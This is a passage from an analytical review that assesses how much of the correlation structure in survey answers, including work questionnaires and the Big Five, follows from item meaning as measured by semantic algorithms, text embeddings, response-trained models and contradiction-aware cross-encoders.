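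| Respondents | Questionnaires | R² from similarity | R² with scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people at a financial company | Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire | .79 | .86 |
| 255 employees of a government research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | .53 | .68 |
| 981 members of the armed forces | Three theories of leadership, commitment, job satisfaction, work outcomes | .47 | .87 |
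| 5,332 business students | NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five test | .004 | not reported |

In the paper's abstract, the researchers say that the algorithms explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance. The 86 percent figure is for the leadership questionnaire with scale membership added, but the 60 percent figure matches none of the four samples. For the three work surveys, similarity alone explains 47 to 79 percent, and similarity with scale membership explains 68 to 87 percent. In their 2024 review, Arnulf and colleagues write of predicting around 80 to 90 percent of people's response patterns, which fits only the first row of the table. That wording could also mislead, because the percentages refer to the variance in correlations between items, not to the share of people's answers that an algorithm can predict.

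Adding scale membership means including which scales the two items belong to as a predictor in the regression. This gives the regression a separate constant for each combination of scales, so the average correlations it predicts between scales will always equal the human ones, even if the similarity scores are random numbers. The researchers present this match as a striking success, but the constants come from the human answers, so the last column of the table does not measure what anyone could have predicted before the survey. Only the column for similarity alone bears on premise 1.

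Even the .79 probably depends a good deal on the signs set by hand. The regression predicted average correlations with the outcome items of −.25 for each of the two passive leadership scales and .42 to .48 for the other seven, so it hardly distinguished among those seven. For "active management by exception", a style of watching for mistakes, it predicted .42, but the human figure was .16. The paper gives no R² for the sign rule alone, so it is unclear how much the algorithms added to it.

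Studies beyond these three samples have also found high predictability. *Semantic Algorithms in the Assessment of Attitudes and Personality* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) lists studies by several groups that predicted survey answers from meaning in research on employee engagement, technology acceptance and work motivation.

### The Big Five exception

On the NEO-FFI, similarity accounted for 0.4 percent of the variance across 1,770 pairs of items. But a scree plot of the students' answers showed five factors very clearly, and items for the same trait correlated at .18 to .28 on average, compared with −.10 to .09 for items for different traits. The regression predicted .04 or .05 for every combination of traits, so its predictions were about the same for two neuroticism items as for a neuroticism item and an openness item.

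Arnulf and colleagues had expected this. They argue that developers of personality tests sometimes avoid items that paraphrase each other, so that a scale does not look consistent merely because its items repeat each other. In 2018 the group reanalysed the same four data sets respondent by respondent and again found that meaning had little influence on the personality answers. They suggested that personality items cover habits and past behaviour, which occur together for reasons other than language, whereas work surveys measure opinions about abstractions. The second analysis is only limited confirmation of the first, since it used the same answers and one of the same algorithms.

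Details of the method give some support to the rival explanation that the algorithms were too weak. MI measures degrees of similarity only between nouns and between verbs. Adjectives and adverbs must match exactly, so "nervous" and "anxious" count as unrelated, which is a serious handicap in analysing a test of temperament. The texts for latent semantic analysis came from the business and general press, chosen for their relevance to workplace surveys. The personality test also had no large block of negative correlations that a rule about signs could have predicted.

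Much newer models make similar mistakes. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone*, tested a sentence model before giving it any special training. It rated "I often feel blue" about as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (.26) as to another depression item, "I feel that my life lacks direction" (.28), apparently because the first two share the word "often". Hommel and Arslan also cite work by Wulff and Mata in which similarities from an OpenAI embedding model correlated at .22 with people's item correlations, or about 5 percent of the variance. After training on survey data, Hommel and Arslan's own model reached .71 in a pilot study and .59 on new items, or roughly 50 and 35 percent. That training used people's answers, so the model's success doesn't show which of the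 two explanations is right.

Arnulf and colleagues warned in 2014 that future algorithms might do better, and sentence embeddings have since recovered part of the Big Five structure from item texts. The figure of .004 is therefore better read as a limit of the 2014 algorithms than as a measure of how little meaning contributes to personality answers. But the two explanations are compatible, because a crude measure of similarity will miss links between items that do not paraphrase each other.

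### Filling in missing answers

In 2018 three of the researchers used the theory to manufacture answers. They took 153 people's answers to the leadership questionnaire, deleted between 9 and 42 of each person's 45 answers, and had a program replace them. In outline, it estimated a missing answer B from another answer A as

B = A − .79 × s

where s is the MI similarity of the two items and −.79 is the slope that related similarity to the average distance between answers in the same data. For pairs that should correlate negatively, the program started from 6 − A instead of A. It then averaged the 44 estimates for each missing answer, one from each other item. As a control, the researchers ran the program with random numbers between −1 and 1 in place of the similarities.

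With 39 answers deleted, the averages on the ten scales were off by .25 points on the five-point scale, compared with .47 in the control. A person's simulated answers correlated with the real ones at .44 on average with 42 answers deleted (control .14), but at .34 with 39 deleted (control .31). The simulated answers did not reproduce the factor structure. Based on the number of eigenvalues above 1, the real answers had nine factors, the version with 39 simulated answers had three, and its control had eighteen. Arnulf and colleagues later described the simulation as a fairly precise prediction of 40 answers from the first four or five, which is fair for the scale averages but not for individual answers.

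As the researchers acknowledge, the formula oddly moves B further away from A the more similar the two items are. The program's success can therefore hardly come from giving similar answers to similar items. It probably comes from the information about which items point in the same direction. The control also lacked this information, since about half of its random numbers were negative. With 42 answers deleted, the control's scale averages all lay between 2.97 and 3.23, close to the midpoint, as expected if the program kept reversing answers at random. A control with the right signs and random sizes would have been a better test of similarity.

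The researchers also tried a 20-item questionnaire on motivation and relations with the employer, with 100 respondents. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at .56 on average, against .10 for the control. The researchers got this result only after changing the formula, because the first version had disappointed them.

### What a high figure implies about attitudes

The R² of .79 was calculated across 990 pairs of items, not across the 1,649 people. Arnulf and colleagues give the example of one person who rates two items 6 and 7 and another who rates them 1 and 2. If both items average 4, the first person adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the covariance and the second adds −3 × −2 = 6, even though their attitudes are opposite. It is therefore impossible to tell from the correlation which of them likes the job. The similarity of the items doesn't help either, because it is the same whether the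 statements are true or false of a person.

The respondents may still have had attitudes. As in the toy model of the previous section, the meaning of the items may determine which answers go together, but without differences between the respondents there would be no correlations to predict. We would expect a high R² both from people who hold firm, differing opinions and express them consistently, and from people with no opinion who try to stay consistent with their first answer.

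In their 2018 reanalysis, the researchers argued that correlations filter out the strength of attitudes. For each of 7,787 respondents, they computed the product of each pair of ratings, which depends on strength, and the distance between the two ratings, which mostly does not. For example, ratings of 4 and 5 are the same distance apart as ratings of 1 and 2, but their product is 20 rather than 2. In all four data sets, including the personality test, the distances averaged over respondents resembled the correlation matrix more closely than the averaged products did.

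This result is close to inevitable for arithmetic reasons. If each item's ratings have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two items is exactly 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation, regardless of what produced the answers. The researchers used absolute distances between unscaled ratings, which weakens this relationship but doesn't remove it. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that attitudes played little part in the answers, and it gives little support to the group's later, broader critique that rating scales measure language.

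A high figure weakens claims that one workplace factor causes another. In the sample from the research agency, the statistical link between inspiring leadership and effort disappeared once the analysis controlled for intrinsic motivation, or how much employees enjoyed their work for its own sake. Psychologists usually take such a result to mean that leadership affects effort through motivation. The items' similarities in meaning showed the same pattern, with leadership close to motivation, motivation close to effort, and leadership further from effort. A survey that reproduces this pattern therefore adds little evidence about how managers affect their staff, even if every employee answered sincerely.

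## How much of the human Big Five text embeddings recover

The algorithms of 2014 could not relate "nervous" to "anxious", so their failure on the Big Five left open how much of the structure comes from the meaning of the items. Newer language models detect such relations easily. Several groups have used them to look for the Big Five in text alone and have found a fair amount of it, though not always the same part.

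### Adjectives next to a blank

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Andrew Cutler and David Condon began with 435 adjectives, much as the founders of the Big Five had begun with adjectives. The words came from a 1996 study by Saucier and Goldberg, who had found the five factors in 899 sets of self-ratings and peer ratings. Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to guess missing words, and gave it the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and [adjective] personality", with one of the adjectives filled in.

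To guess the missing words, DeBERTa computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each blank that reflects which words would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists to get the adjective's vector. "Kind" and "generous" get similar vectors if the same words fit well beside both. The 435 vectors give 94,395 pairwise correlations, and the rest of the analysis is the same as for ratings.

The first three unrotated components matched those in the human ratings with congruences of .89, .79 and .79. They roughly correspond to agreeableness ("amiable" and "sincere" load high), extraversion ("excitable" against "reserved") and conscientiousness ("exacting" against "lax"). The fourth mixed words for neuroticism and openness, such as "emotional" and "philosophical". The fifth was hard to interpret, and only seven of the 435 adjectives had their largest loading on it.

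The missing rotation does not seem to explain the weak fourth and fifth components. When Cutler and Condon rotated both solutions, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness matched at .79 to .85, but neuroticism and openness still resembled other factors more than their own counterparts. Rotation does help the later factors in human data. In the 1996 ratings, the usual rotation lowers the first component's share of the variance that the five explain together from 32 to 27 percent and raises the fifth's from 10 to 12 percent.

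Cutler and Condon attribute people's ratings largely to meaning, partly because 75 percent of the correlations had the same sign in both sets of data. Chance would give about 50 percent, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Most of the disagreements involved human correlations too close to zero for their sign to be certain.

Cutler and Condon's method also measures something broader than the meaning of a word. The words that fit beside "kind" in a description of someone depend on what writers have noticed about kind people, just as the similarity of "It is raining" and "The lawn is wet" depends on a fact about rain. They tried several models and sentences before settling on these, which could have made the result look better than it should. However, averaging over eight quite different sentences gave .93, .83 and .81 for the first three components, so the result did not depend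 heavily on the choice of sentence.

### Questionnaire items and facets

Work on questionnaires came later and mostly uses embeddings of whole sentences. Yanitski and Westbury review two of these studies. In one, Guenole and colleagues (2025) combined the text of all the items in each facet into one embedding, then factored the cosine similarities between facets. Facets are the narrower traits that make up each of the Big Five, such as anxiety within neuroticism. This method recovered most of the expected structure for the IPIP-NEO and for a questionnaire based on HEXACO, a six-factor theory. The loadings correlated substantially with those from human answers, but congruence was often below .85, the lower limit for fair similarity.

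Milano and colleagues (2025) analysed single items from four questionnaires, including one on the Big Five and one on depression, anxiety and stress. On average, more than 70 percent of the items for a trait or symptom had their largest loading on the same component. This is a slightly lenient measure of recovery, because two traits could both score well while sharing a component.

Yanitski and Westbury did the most detailed comparison in October 2026, using the 50-item questionnaire, the 874,434 respondents and the Qwen embeddings described earlier. They extracted five factors from the cosines, rotated them without using the scoring key or the human results, and then matched each semantic factor to the human factor it resembled most.

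| Semantic factor, named after the trait it matches | Items from that trait (of 10) | Items from other traits | Congruence with the human factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7 | 0 | .92 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | 4 | .84 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 4 | .80 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 2 | .64 |
| Agreeableness | 3 | 7 | .52 |

Only openness reaches the range of fair similarity, although conscientiousness comes very close. The names of the last two factors are mostly uninformative. The "extraversion" factor contains positively worded items about sociability and warmth, such as "I feel comfortable around people" and "I make people feel at ease". Its similarity to human agreeableness is .52, the same as that of the "agreeableness" factor. The "agreeableness" factor consists entirely of reverse-keyed items describing the lack of some quality, such as "I am not really interested in others" and "I am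 not interested in abstract ideas", so negative phrasing seems to have grouped them.

The semantic factors still match the five traits far better than chance. Yanitski and Westbury measured the agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The agreement was .527, while the highest value in 1,000 random reassignments of the trait labels was .292.

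Extraversion and agreeableness probably blend because English describes sociability and warmth in overlapping words. Milano and colleagues found the same overlap and noted that the two traits are also associated in people's answers. But factor analysis can still separate the traits in people's answers. Someone can enjoy parties without caring much about the other guests, and surveying many people reveals this more readily than comparing sentences.

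Both methods recovered conscientiousness well. Cutler and Condon's adjectives also recovered agreeableness and extraversion, while the questionnaire items also recovered openness and neuroticism. Because the results differ by method, neither study shows that some traits are a matter of language and others are not.

The difference probably comes from the choice of words and items. The neuroticism items of this questionnaire include near-paraphrases, such as "I change my mood a lot" and "I have frequent mood swings". On average, the neuroticism items were .13 more similar to each other than to items for other traits, and this gap was no larger than .08 for any other trait. Two of the openness items, "I have excellent ideas" and "I am full of ideas", also have similar wording. A questionnaire with more varied items might measure the same traits in people but make them harder to recover from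 the embeddings.

### No boundary after the fifth factor

The analysis above fixed the number of factors at five, so it did not test whether the embeddings themselves support five. That question matters because the number is part of the Big Five theory.

Yanitski and Westbury first applied five rules for choosing the number of factors. Two rules gave five, two gave six and one gave two, and they settled on five by a convention that ties go to the smaller number. The two rules that gave six work almost identically on these data. The first eigenvalue was 29.63 out of a total of 50, which reflects the similarity that all the items share. The next five were 1.92, 1.74, 1.48, 1.27 and 1.01, a gradual decline with no obvious cutoff.

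They then used a more informative procedure, the comparison-data method:

1. Take a candidate number of factors, k, and fit that many to the observed correlations.
2. Generate artificial data that have exactly those k factors.
3. Draw samples from the artificial data and measure how far their eigenvalues are from the observed ones. This distance is the misfit.
4. Repeat with k + 1 factors and see how much the misfit falls.

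If the data contain k large factors, the misfit should fall sharply when the kth factor is added and only a little after that. For a random subsample of 2,500 respondents, adding the fifth factor reduced the misfit by 57.2 percent, and adding the sixth reduced it by 19.7 percent. With five factors, 16 percent of the one-factor model's misfit remained. For the embeddings, each additional factor reduced the misfit by 9 to 22 percent, with no sharp drop, and nearly half of the one-factor misfit remained with five factors.

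Yanitski and Westbury reversed people's answers to reverse-keyed items, but this cannot have produced the boundary. Reversing an item only changes the signs of its correlations, which does not affect the eigenvalues.

The sharp boundary therefore seems to come from how people differ rather than from how similar the items are in meaning. This is somewhat uncertain because the method treats the embeddings' 4,096 coordinates as if they were respondents. Embeddings also reflect grammar, tone and other features unrelated to personality, which could blur a boundary that exists in the items' meanings. Even so, similarity of meaning, as currently measured, gives no particular reason to expect five factors.

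### What a correlation of .46 amounts to

Across the 1,225 pairs of items, the cosines between their embeddings correlated at .46 with the correlations in people's answers. Similarity of meaning therefore accounts for 21 percent of the variance in the human correlations (.46 squared). Predicting the human correlations from the cosines with a straight line makes the average squared error 21 percent smaller than guessing the average correlation every time. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, shrinks by only 11 percent.

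The figure is also uncertain because it depends on which items are used. When Yanitski and Westbury resampled the 50 items, the 95 percent interval for the correlation ran from .34 to .58, or about 12 to 34 percent of the variance.

The survey had 874,434 respondents, so chance has almost no effect on the human correlations and cannot account for the other 79 percent. Some of the shortfall comes from the embeddings' poor handling of reverse-keyed items, which is a fault in the measure of meaning. The rest could come from other weaknesses of the embeddings or from influences on people's answers unrelated to wording, and a single correlation cannot separate these.

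The relation is strongest among items that people answer alike. Pairs with a human correlation above .20 had an average cosine of .69, compared with .56 for pairs with a human correlation within .10 of zero. The embeddings recover much more than the 0.4 percent of variance that the 2014 algorithms explained on another Big Five questionnaire, but much less than the 47 to 79 percent reported for work surveys, where researchers had also set some of the signs by hand.

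### Embedding models trained on people's answers

Some published figures are much higher than .46, and most of them come from response-trained models. Such a model starts as a general embedding model, which learns from texts, and researchers then adjust it until its cosines match the correlations in survey data.

The best-documented example is SurveyBot3000, by Hommel and Arslan. After teaching their model to recognise contradictions, they trained it on 74,339 pairs of items from public data sets to predict how strongly people's responses to the two items correlate. They kept the test items out of the training data, so the model could not have memorised their correlations. They then chose 246 new items from personality, clinical, social and occupational psychology and from research on attitudes, and registered the model's predictions for the item correlations before collecting responses.

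The table compares SurveyBot3000 with the general model it was built from. Each figure is the correlation between predicted and human correlations.

| Test | General model | SurveyBot3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, pairs of items | .19 | .71 |
| Pilot study, pairs of scales | .33 | .89 |
| New survey, pairs of items | .33 | .59 |
| New survey, pairs of scales | .50 | .84 |

The figures for SurveyBot3000 include a correction for sampling error, which adds between .01 and .04, so it explains very little of the gap. In the new survey, the rules that Hommel and Arslan had registered for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 of 470 people, and they adopted looser rules that left 387. The change probably doesn't matter much, because the item result was between .57 and .59 under every set of rules they tried.

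Feraco and Toffalini (2025) used another response-trained model, mpnet-personality. According to Yanitski and Westbury, the cosines between its embeddings of the items in a character strengths questionnaire correlated at .67 with the correlations between those items in 31,697 people's answers, which is 45 percent of the variance. Feraco and Toffalini also tested whether the items of each short scale fit a single factor. Every scale that fit a single factor in the cosines also did so in people's answers, but so did about half of the scales that did not fit one in the cosines.

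However accurate, these predictions are weak evidence for premise 1, because the training used people's answers. Hommel and Arslan write that SurveyBot3000 explained 71 percent of the variance in correlations between scales "based on nothing but semantic information contained in the items". The model did receive only the items when it was tested, but training had already changed how it processed them, and one stated purpose of that training was "to teach it about personality structure".

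Suppose that people who trust others also tend to be cheerful, and that the training data contain many pairs of items showing this. Training then moves the vectors for trust and cheerfulness closer together. The model is then given two new items, "I believe most people mean well" and "I laugh a lot", and correctly predicts that they correlate. No one has answered these items before, and the model used only their text. But the two sentences do not mean similar things, and the prediction is right because the model learned from earlier respondents' answers that trust and cheerfulness go together.

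Vuorre (2025), in *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, recommended the study after three reviews. One reviewer raised a related objection, doubting that the predictions rest only on semantic information, because even a small general model may have learned which items appear together in online studies and item collections. Hommel and Arslan responded by searching the texts used to train their starting model, to check whether leaked items explained its accuracy. The search addresses leaked items but not the effect of later training the model on human correlations.

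Part of the improvement from .33 to .59 came from a better grasp of meaning rather than knowledge about people. Training corrected some misreadings, such as the starting model treating items as alike because both contain "often". It also taught the model about contradictions, which are part of meaning. The general model's result therefore probably understates what meaning can predict, while SurveyBot3000's result reflects both meaning and facts about respondents, in unknown proportions. A cleaner test would use a model trained to recognise contradictions but never trained on survey answers.

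The results in the table also depend on the choice of items, so no single percentage describes how much of people's answers follows from meaning, even for one model. The same general model scored .19 for pairs of items in one study and .33 in the other. SurveyBot3000 reached .75 among items on work but only .34 among items on attitudes. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitude items correlate weakly with each other, which leaves less variance to explain.

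### Why the figures rise from items to scales

In each test, both models predicted correlations between scales better than correlations between items. Most of this improvement comes from averaging. Each item shares some content with the rest of its scale and has some of its own, such as an unusual word or a particular situation. Averaging the embeddings of a scale's items keeps the shared content and cancels much of the rest. Adding up people's answers to the same items has a similar effect.

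Suppose that half of the variance in the cosines, and half of the variance in the human correlations, reflects how closely two traits are related. Let the other half in each case be peculiar to single items and unrelated between the two measures. The correlation between the measures is then

.5 / (.5 + .5) = .50

If averaging shrinks the peculiar part to a fifth of its size, the correlation becomes

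.5 / (.5 + .1) = .83

The embedding model captures the meaning of the text no better than before. Two findings from Hommel and Arslan fit this. Their general model's result rose from .33 to .50 without further training, and SurveyBot3000 did better on scales with at least five items (.88, compared with .83 for all scales, both without the correction for sampling error).

Averaging also adds information that the embeddings do not contain, because the published scoring key determines which items are averaged together. An analysis of IPIP-NEO facets likewise starts after psychologists have sorted the 300 items into 30 facets, and only has to sort those 30 into five groups. Guenole and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the meanings of facets fall roughly into the expected groups, but weaker evidence that someone with only the 300 sentences would find those groups.

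The appropriate comparison for a language model depends on the claim. If researchers report that a model's 300 separate answers form five factors, they should compare this with the embedding results for individual items. The higher embedding results for scales are the right comparison for a claim that the model's scores for conscientiousness and achievement correlate as they do in people.

### How the theory helps the match

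Studies of semantic structure usually take something from the theory they are testing, most often the number of factors. Extracting five factors guarantees five groups to compare with the five traits, even if the data would have supported two or eight. Research on people also extracts five, but the comparison-data method independently supports that number for human data and not for embeddings.

Guenole and colleagues also used a target rotation, which, unlike an ordinary rotation, finds the loadings closest to a pattern specified in advance, in this case the one the theory predicts. This is legitimate, but it favours the theory. Because the five factors may correlate, each can point in any direction in a five-dimensional space. Four angles specify a direction, so the procedure can adjust 5 × 4 = 20 numbers to improve the fit. The loadings of 30 facets on five factors make 150 numbers, so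 20 adjustments cannot create a match where there is none, though they can make a partial match look closer. Congruence often stayed below .85 even with this advantage, which makes the result informative.

Yanitski and Westbury's results show how much it can help to supply each item's trait in advance. When they did so, 44 of the 50 items were closer to the average of the other items for their own trait than to the average for any other trait. When they instead used factor analysis to find the groups, only 33 items ended up on the factor matched to their trait.

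In another analysis, they grouped the items with a network method and varied how many of the 4,096 coordinates they kept. With all the coordinates, agreement with the five traits was .454 on the scale from 0 to 1. It rose to .704 when they chose the number of coordinates using a criterion based mostly on agreement with the theory. They note that this is not independent confirmation.

The choice of embedding model can have the same effect. Yanitski and Westbury used the largest of three related models, partly because it was the only one for which both of their main rules gave five factors. When they extracted five factors with each model, the middle-sized one agreed with the traits considerably better than the largest (.693 against .527), so their choice did not inflate the match between items and traits.

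### What "much of the covariance" can fairly mean

With a general embedding model, similarity of meaning accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance in item correlations on the one Big Five questionnaire that researchers have compared in this much detail, so the "much" in premise 1 cannot mean "most" for the Big Five. Grouping the items by similarity recognisably recovers three of the five traits but blends the other two, and the similarities don't indicate that there should be five factors. Figures above one half come from correlations between whole scales and from models trained on respondents' data.

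The one-fifth figure is a rough estimate. It could be too low if embeddings misread items, or too high if the embedding model was trained on text that lists this well-known questionnaire by trait, which Yanitski and Westbury could not rule out. A defender of the argument can reasonably say that meaning accounts for a substantial part of the pattern and that better measures may raise the figure.

Although text embeddings only partly recover the human Big Five, they come close to the results reported for language models. In the semantic analysis, 33 of 50 items (66 percent) fell on the factor matched to their trait. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the corresponding share for the best models' answers was over 72 percent, on a much longer questionnaire. A model's answers would be harder to explain by item meaning if they clearly separated extraversion from agreeableness or, like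 people's answers, showed a sharp boundary after the fifth factor.

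## Opposed items and human values: where similarity of meaning needs correction

Raw cosine similarities account for about a fifth of the variance in the Big Five item correlations, but they are systematically wrong for statements that contradict each other. Questionnaires contain many such statements, and embeddings usually place them close together. Researchers have tried several corrections, each of which uses information from outside the two sentences being compared.

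### Why embeddings place opposites together

"I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background" are near opposites, but their cosine was .35 in the general embedding model that Hommel and Arslan started from. "I am the life of the party" and "I make friends easily" had a cosine of .32, although one would expect the same people to agree with both.

Hommel and Arslan trace the problem to abstract features of language that most sentences share. These features push all cosines upward, so negative values are rare. Opposites also share a topic. Embedding models learn meaning largely from the contexts in which words occur, and people use "talkative" and "quiet" to describe behaviour in the same situations. A cosine is therefore a better measure of how related two statements are than of whether they agree.

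Yanitski and Westbury checked this for all pairs of items in the 50-item Big Five questionnaire.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Mean cosine | Mean correlation in people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, keyed alike | 115 | .71 | .39 |
| Same trait, keyed in opposite directions | 110 | .58 | −.34 |
| Different traits | 1,000 | .57 | .02 |

People's answers correlated negatively for all 110 opposed pairs, but the embeddings of these items were about as similar as those of items for different traits (the average cosines differed by .016, with a 95 percent interval that included zero). Cosines were .12 lower for opposed items than for items keyed alike, so the embeddings reflected a difference in meaning but not that the items conflict. The cosines therefore predicted the strength of the human correlations regardless of sign (.53) somewhat better than the correlations themselves (.46).

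The embeddings do contain some information about an item's direction. Yanitski and Westbury subtracted the embedding of "anxious" from that of "calm" to get an axis, and placed the items on it, with "anxious" at 0 and "calm" at 1. "I am relaxed most of the time" scored .82 and "I get upset easily" scored .37. An ordinary cosine gives this axis no special weight among the thousands along which embeddings can differ. In the toy model described earlier, the matrix S could give it more weight, but someone would first have to know that the axis matters, and here the researchers chose the two words that define it.

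### Flipping signs with the scoring key

Psychologists reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items, and Guenole and colleagues tried an equivalent for embeddings. They multiplied the embedding of each reverse-keyed item by −1. Since

cos(−u, v) = −cos(u, v)

every similarity between a flipped item and an unflipped one changes sign, and the others stay the same. The cosine between "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" goes from .63 to −.63.

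The flip makes far too many pairs negative. The questionnaire has 18 reverse-keyed and 32 forward-keyed items, which make 18 × 32 = 576 pairs with one of each. All the original cosines were positive, so all 576 become negative. Only 110 of these pairs are opposed statements about the same trait. The other 466 include pairs such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I get chores done right away", which have no obvious conflict.

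Flipping the embedding also has a different effect from reversing answers. When a psychologist reverses the answers to "I don't talk a lot", its negative correlation with "I am the life of the party" becomes positive, but flipping its embedding turns a positive similarity negative. The two would have the same effect only if the embeddings of opposed statements already pointed in opposite directions.

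The scoring key is part of the published norms, so the result no longer comes from item meaning alone. The key adds little for an item like "I don't talk a lot", because any reader who knows what extraversion is could work out the direction. But the sign still comes from the people who wrote the questionnaire rather than from the embeddings, much as the researchers supplied it by hand in the 2014 leadership study. Yanitski and Westbury also describe a workaround by Jung and Seo (2025), who reworded reverse-keyed items before embedding them, so that "I don't talk a lot" became "I talk a lot". This also requires the key, and Jung and Seo acknowledged that it may change what the items mean.

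### Subtracting the average item

Pellert and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no key, called SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials). It subtracts the average embedding of all the items in the questionnaire from the embedding of each item:

vᵢ = uᵢ − ū, where ū = (1/n) Σ uⱼ

Here uᵢ is the embedding of item i and n is the number of items. The subtraction removes what all the items share, such as being short statements about a person. The remaining vectors can point in opposite directions, so their similarities can be negative.

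In fact, some of them have to be. The centred vectors always sum to zero:

Σ vᵢ = Σ uᵢ − nū = 0

The squared length of this sum is therefore zero as well. Written out, that gives

0 = Σ |vᵢ|² + 2 Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. The first term is positive unless all the embeddings are identical, so the second must be negative, and at least some pairs must have a negative cosine. If the centred vectors all have the same length, the average cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), or −.02 for 50 items. The same would be true of 50 cooking recipes or 50 lists of random numbers.

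Negative similarities after centring are therefore no evidence that the method has detected opposition. Pellert and colleagues report that SQuID widened the range of similarities in three personality questionnaires by an average of 148 to 262 percent, and they interpret this as a sign that the embeddings capture negative relationships. But removing a large shared component tends to widen the range whatever the texts are about. Testing for opposition requires checking whether the right pairs turn negative.

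Subtracting the average of all items, or centring, may not separate reverse-keyed items from the items they oppose. In the toy model, the two party items shared a coordinate of .90 for their topic and had .43 and −.43 for outgoingness. If they were the only items, their average would be (.90, 0), and subtracting it would leave .43 and −.43, with a cosine of −1. Suppose instead that the questionnaire covers five topics equally, each with its own axis, and that outgoing and quiet items balance out. The average is then only .18 on each topic axis. After centring, both party items still have .72 on their own topic and −.18 on each of the other four, and their cosine falls only from .63 to .56. Centring removes what the whole questionnaire has in common, but most opposed items share a topic that the rest of the questionnaire does not.

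Pellert and colleagues accept that reverse-keyed items need more work. They suggest computing one average for the regular items and another for the reverse-keyed items, and subtracting each from its own group. By the same algebra, each group would then sum to zero, and so would the products between the groups:

(Σ vᵢ over regular items) · (Σ vⱼ over reverse-keyed items) = 0

With this change, the average product between a regular and a reverse-keyed item would be exactly zero rather than negative. The change would also require the scoring key.

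SQuID as published uses no answers and no scoring key, so its results come from item meaning alone. However, the similarity it computes between two items depends on the other items in the questionnaire. The same two sentences about parties would get a different value in a Big Five questionnaire than in a test of sociability.

### Training on contradictions

Hommel and Arslan taught their embedding model about opposites with labels from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels do not measure how closely two sentences are related, so Hommel and Arslan took the size of each pair's similarity from the general model and gave contradictions a negative sign. For example, "the moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" had a cosine of .46, so the target became −.46. The model then learned to reproduce these signed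 values.

Yanitski and Westbury used the same kind of labels without embeddings. An embedding model converts each sentence into numbers separately, and the comparison comes afterwards. A cross-encoder is a model that processes both sentences together, so it can relate "don't" in one to "party" in the other. Theirs estimates the probability that one sentence implies the other and the probability that it contradicts the other. The similarity is

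P(implies) − P(contradicts)

averaged over the two possible orders of the sentences. The order matters because "I am a nurse" implies "I have a job", but not the other way round.

This method gave "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" a score of −1.00, the lowest possible. Opposed items for the same trait averaged −.79 and items keyed alike averaged .20, so the method clearly gives negative scores to the right pairs. But it also gives them to many others, including 71 percent of the pairs for different traits, which barely correlate on average in people's answers. The sentences about the moon and the sun contradict each other only if they describe the same moment. A model trained on many such labels may treat two unrelated statements about a person as conflicting descriptions, which could explain these negative scores.

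The outside information here is people's judgments about sentences, not ratings of their own personalities. By the standard set for the toy model, this still counts as semantics alone, because a competent reader of English knows that someone who doesn't talk a lot is unlikely to be the life of the party. The cross-encoder therefore avoids the main problem with SurveyBot3000.

### How the corrections compare with people's answers

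Yanitski and Westbury correlated the similarities from each method with the correlations in people's answers across all 1,225 pairs of items, first using the raw answers and then after reversing the answers to reverse-keyed items.

| Method | Outside information | Raw answers | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | None | .456 | .434 |
| Sign-flipping | Scoring key | .444 | .137 |
| SQuID | The other items | .490 | .567 |
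| Cross-encoder | Judgments about contradictions | .561 | .063 |

Sign-flipping does not improve results on the raw answers, and it does badly on the reversed answers, the kind its proposers meant it for. Guenole and colleagues had more success with one questionnaire when they flipped items before averaging them into facets. On another questionnaire, flipping recovered the factors less often than the alternatives did.

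Reversing answers removes the opposition between items, so a measure that captures opposition should agree better with the raw answers. The cross-encoder does, by a wide margin. SQuID agrees better with the reversed answers, which suggests that it mostly separates traits more sharply and does little to separate the two ends of a trait.

With a correlation of .561, the cross-encoder accounts for 31 percent of the variance in the raw correlations, compared with 21 percent for raw cosines. If that result holds up, the estimate of one fifth was too low, and meaning accounts for nearly a third of the variance when contradiction is counted as part of meaning. But the result comes from one analysis of 50 items. Yanitski and Westbury did not test the difference, and .561 lies inside the interval they gave for raw cosines (.34 to .58).

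None of the corrections brought the five factors closer to the human ones. The average congruence was .74 for raw cosines, .62 for SQuID, .45 for sign-flipping and .29 for the cross-encoder. The cross-encoder's figure was low because its scores could not all be correlations among the same items. For example, "I am asleep", "I am cooking" and "I am driving" each contradict the other two, so all three pairs could score −1, but no set of answers to three items can have all three correlations below −.5. The scores for the 50 items broke such limits so badly that Yanitski and Westbury had to alter them before extracting factors. SQuID's centred vectors sum to zero, which makes each item exactly the negative of the sum of the others, and factor analysis works poorly on items that determine each other completely. Contradiction scores and centred similarities can therefore predict how two items correlate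 and still be poorly suited to factor analysis.

The cross-encoder's advantage does not seem to come from processing two sentences together. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, compared 12 cross-encoders with the answers of 502 German speakers to two questionnaires, the NEO-FFI and a test of traits linked to personality disorders. They paired the items of one questionnaire with those of the other, then averaged the results for each combination of a Big Five trait and a disorder trait. For the German wording, similarity significantly predicted the strength of the correlations in 8 of the 12 models, and the best model accounted for 33 percent of the variance.

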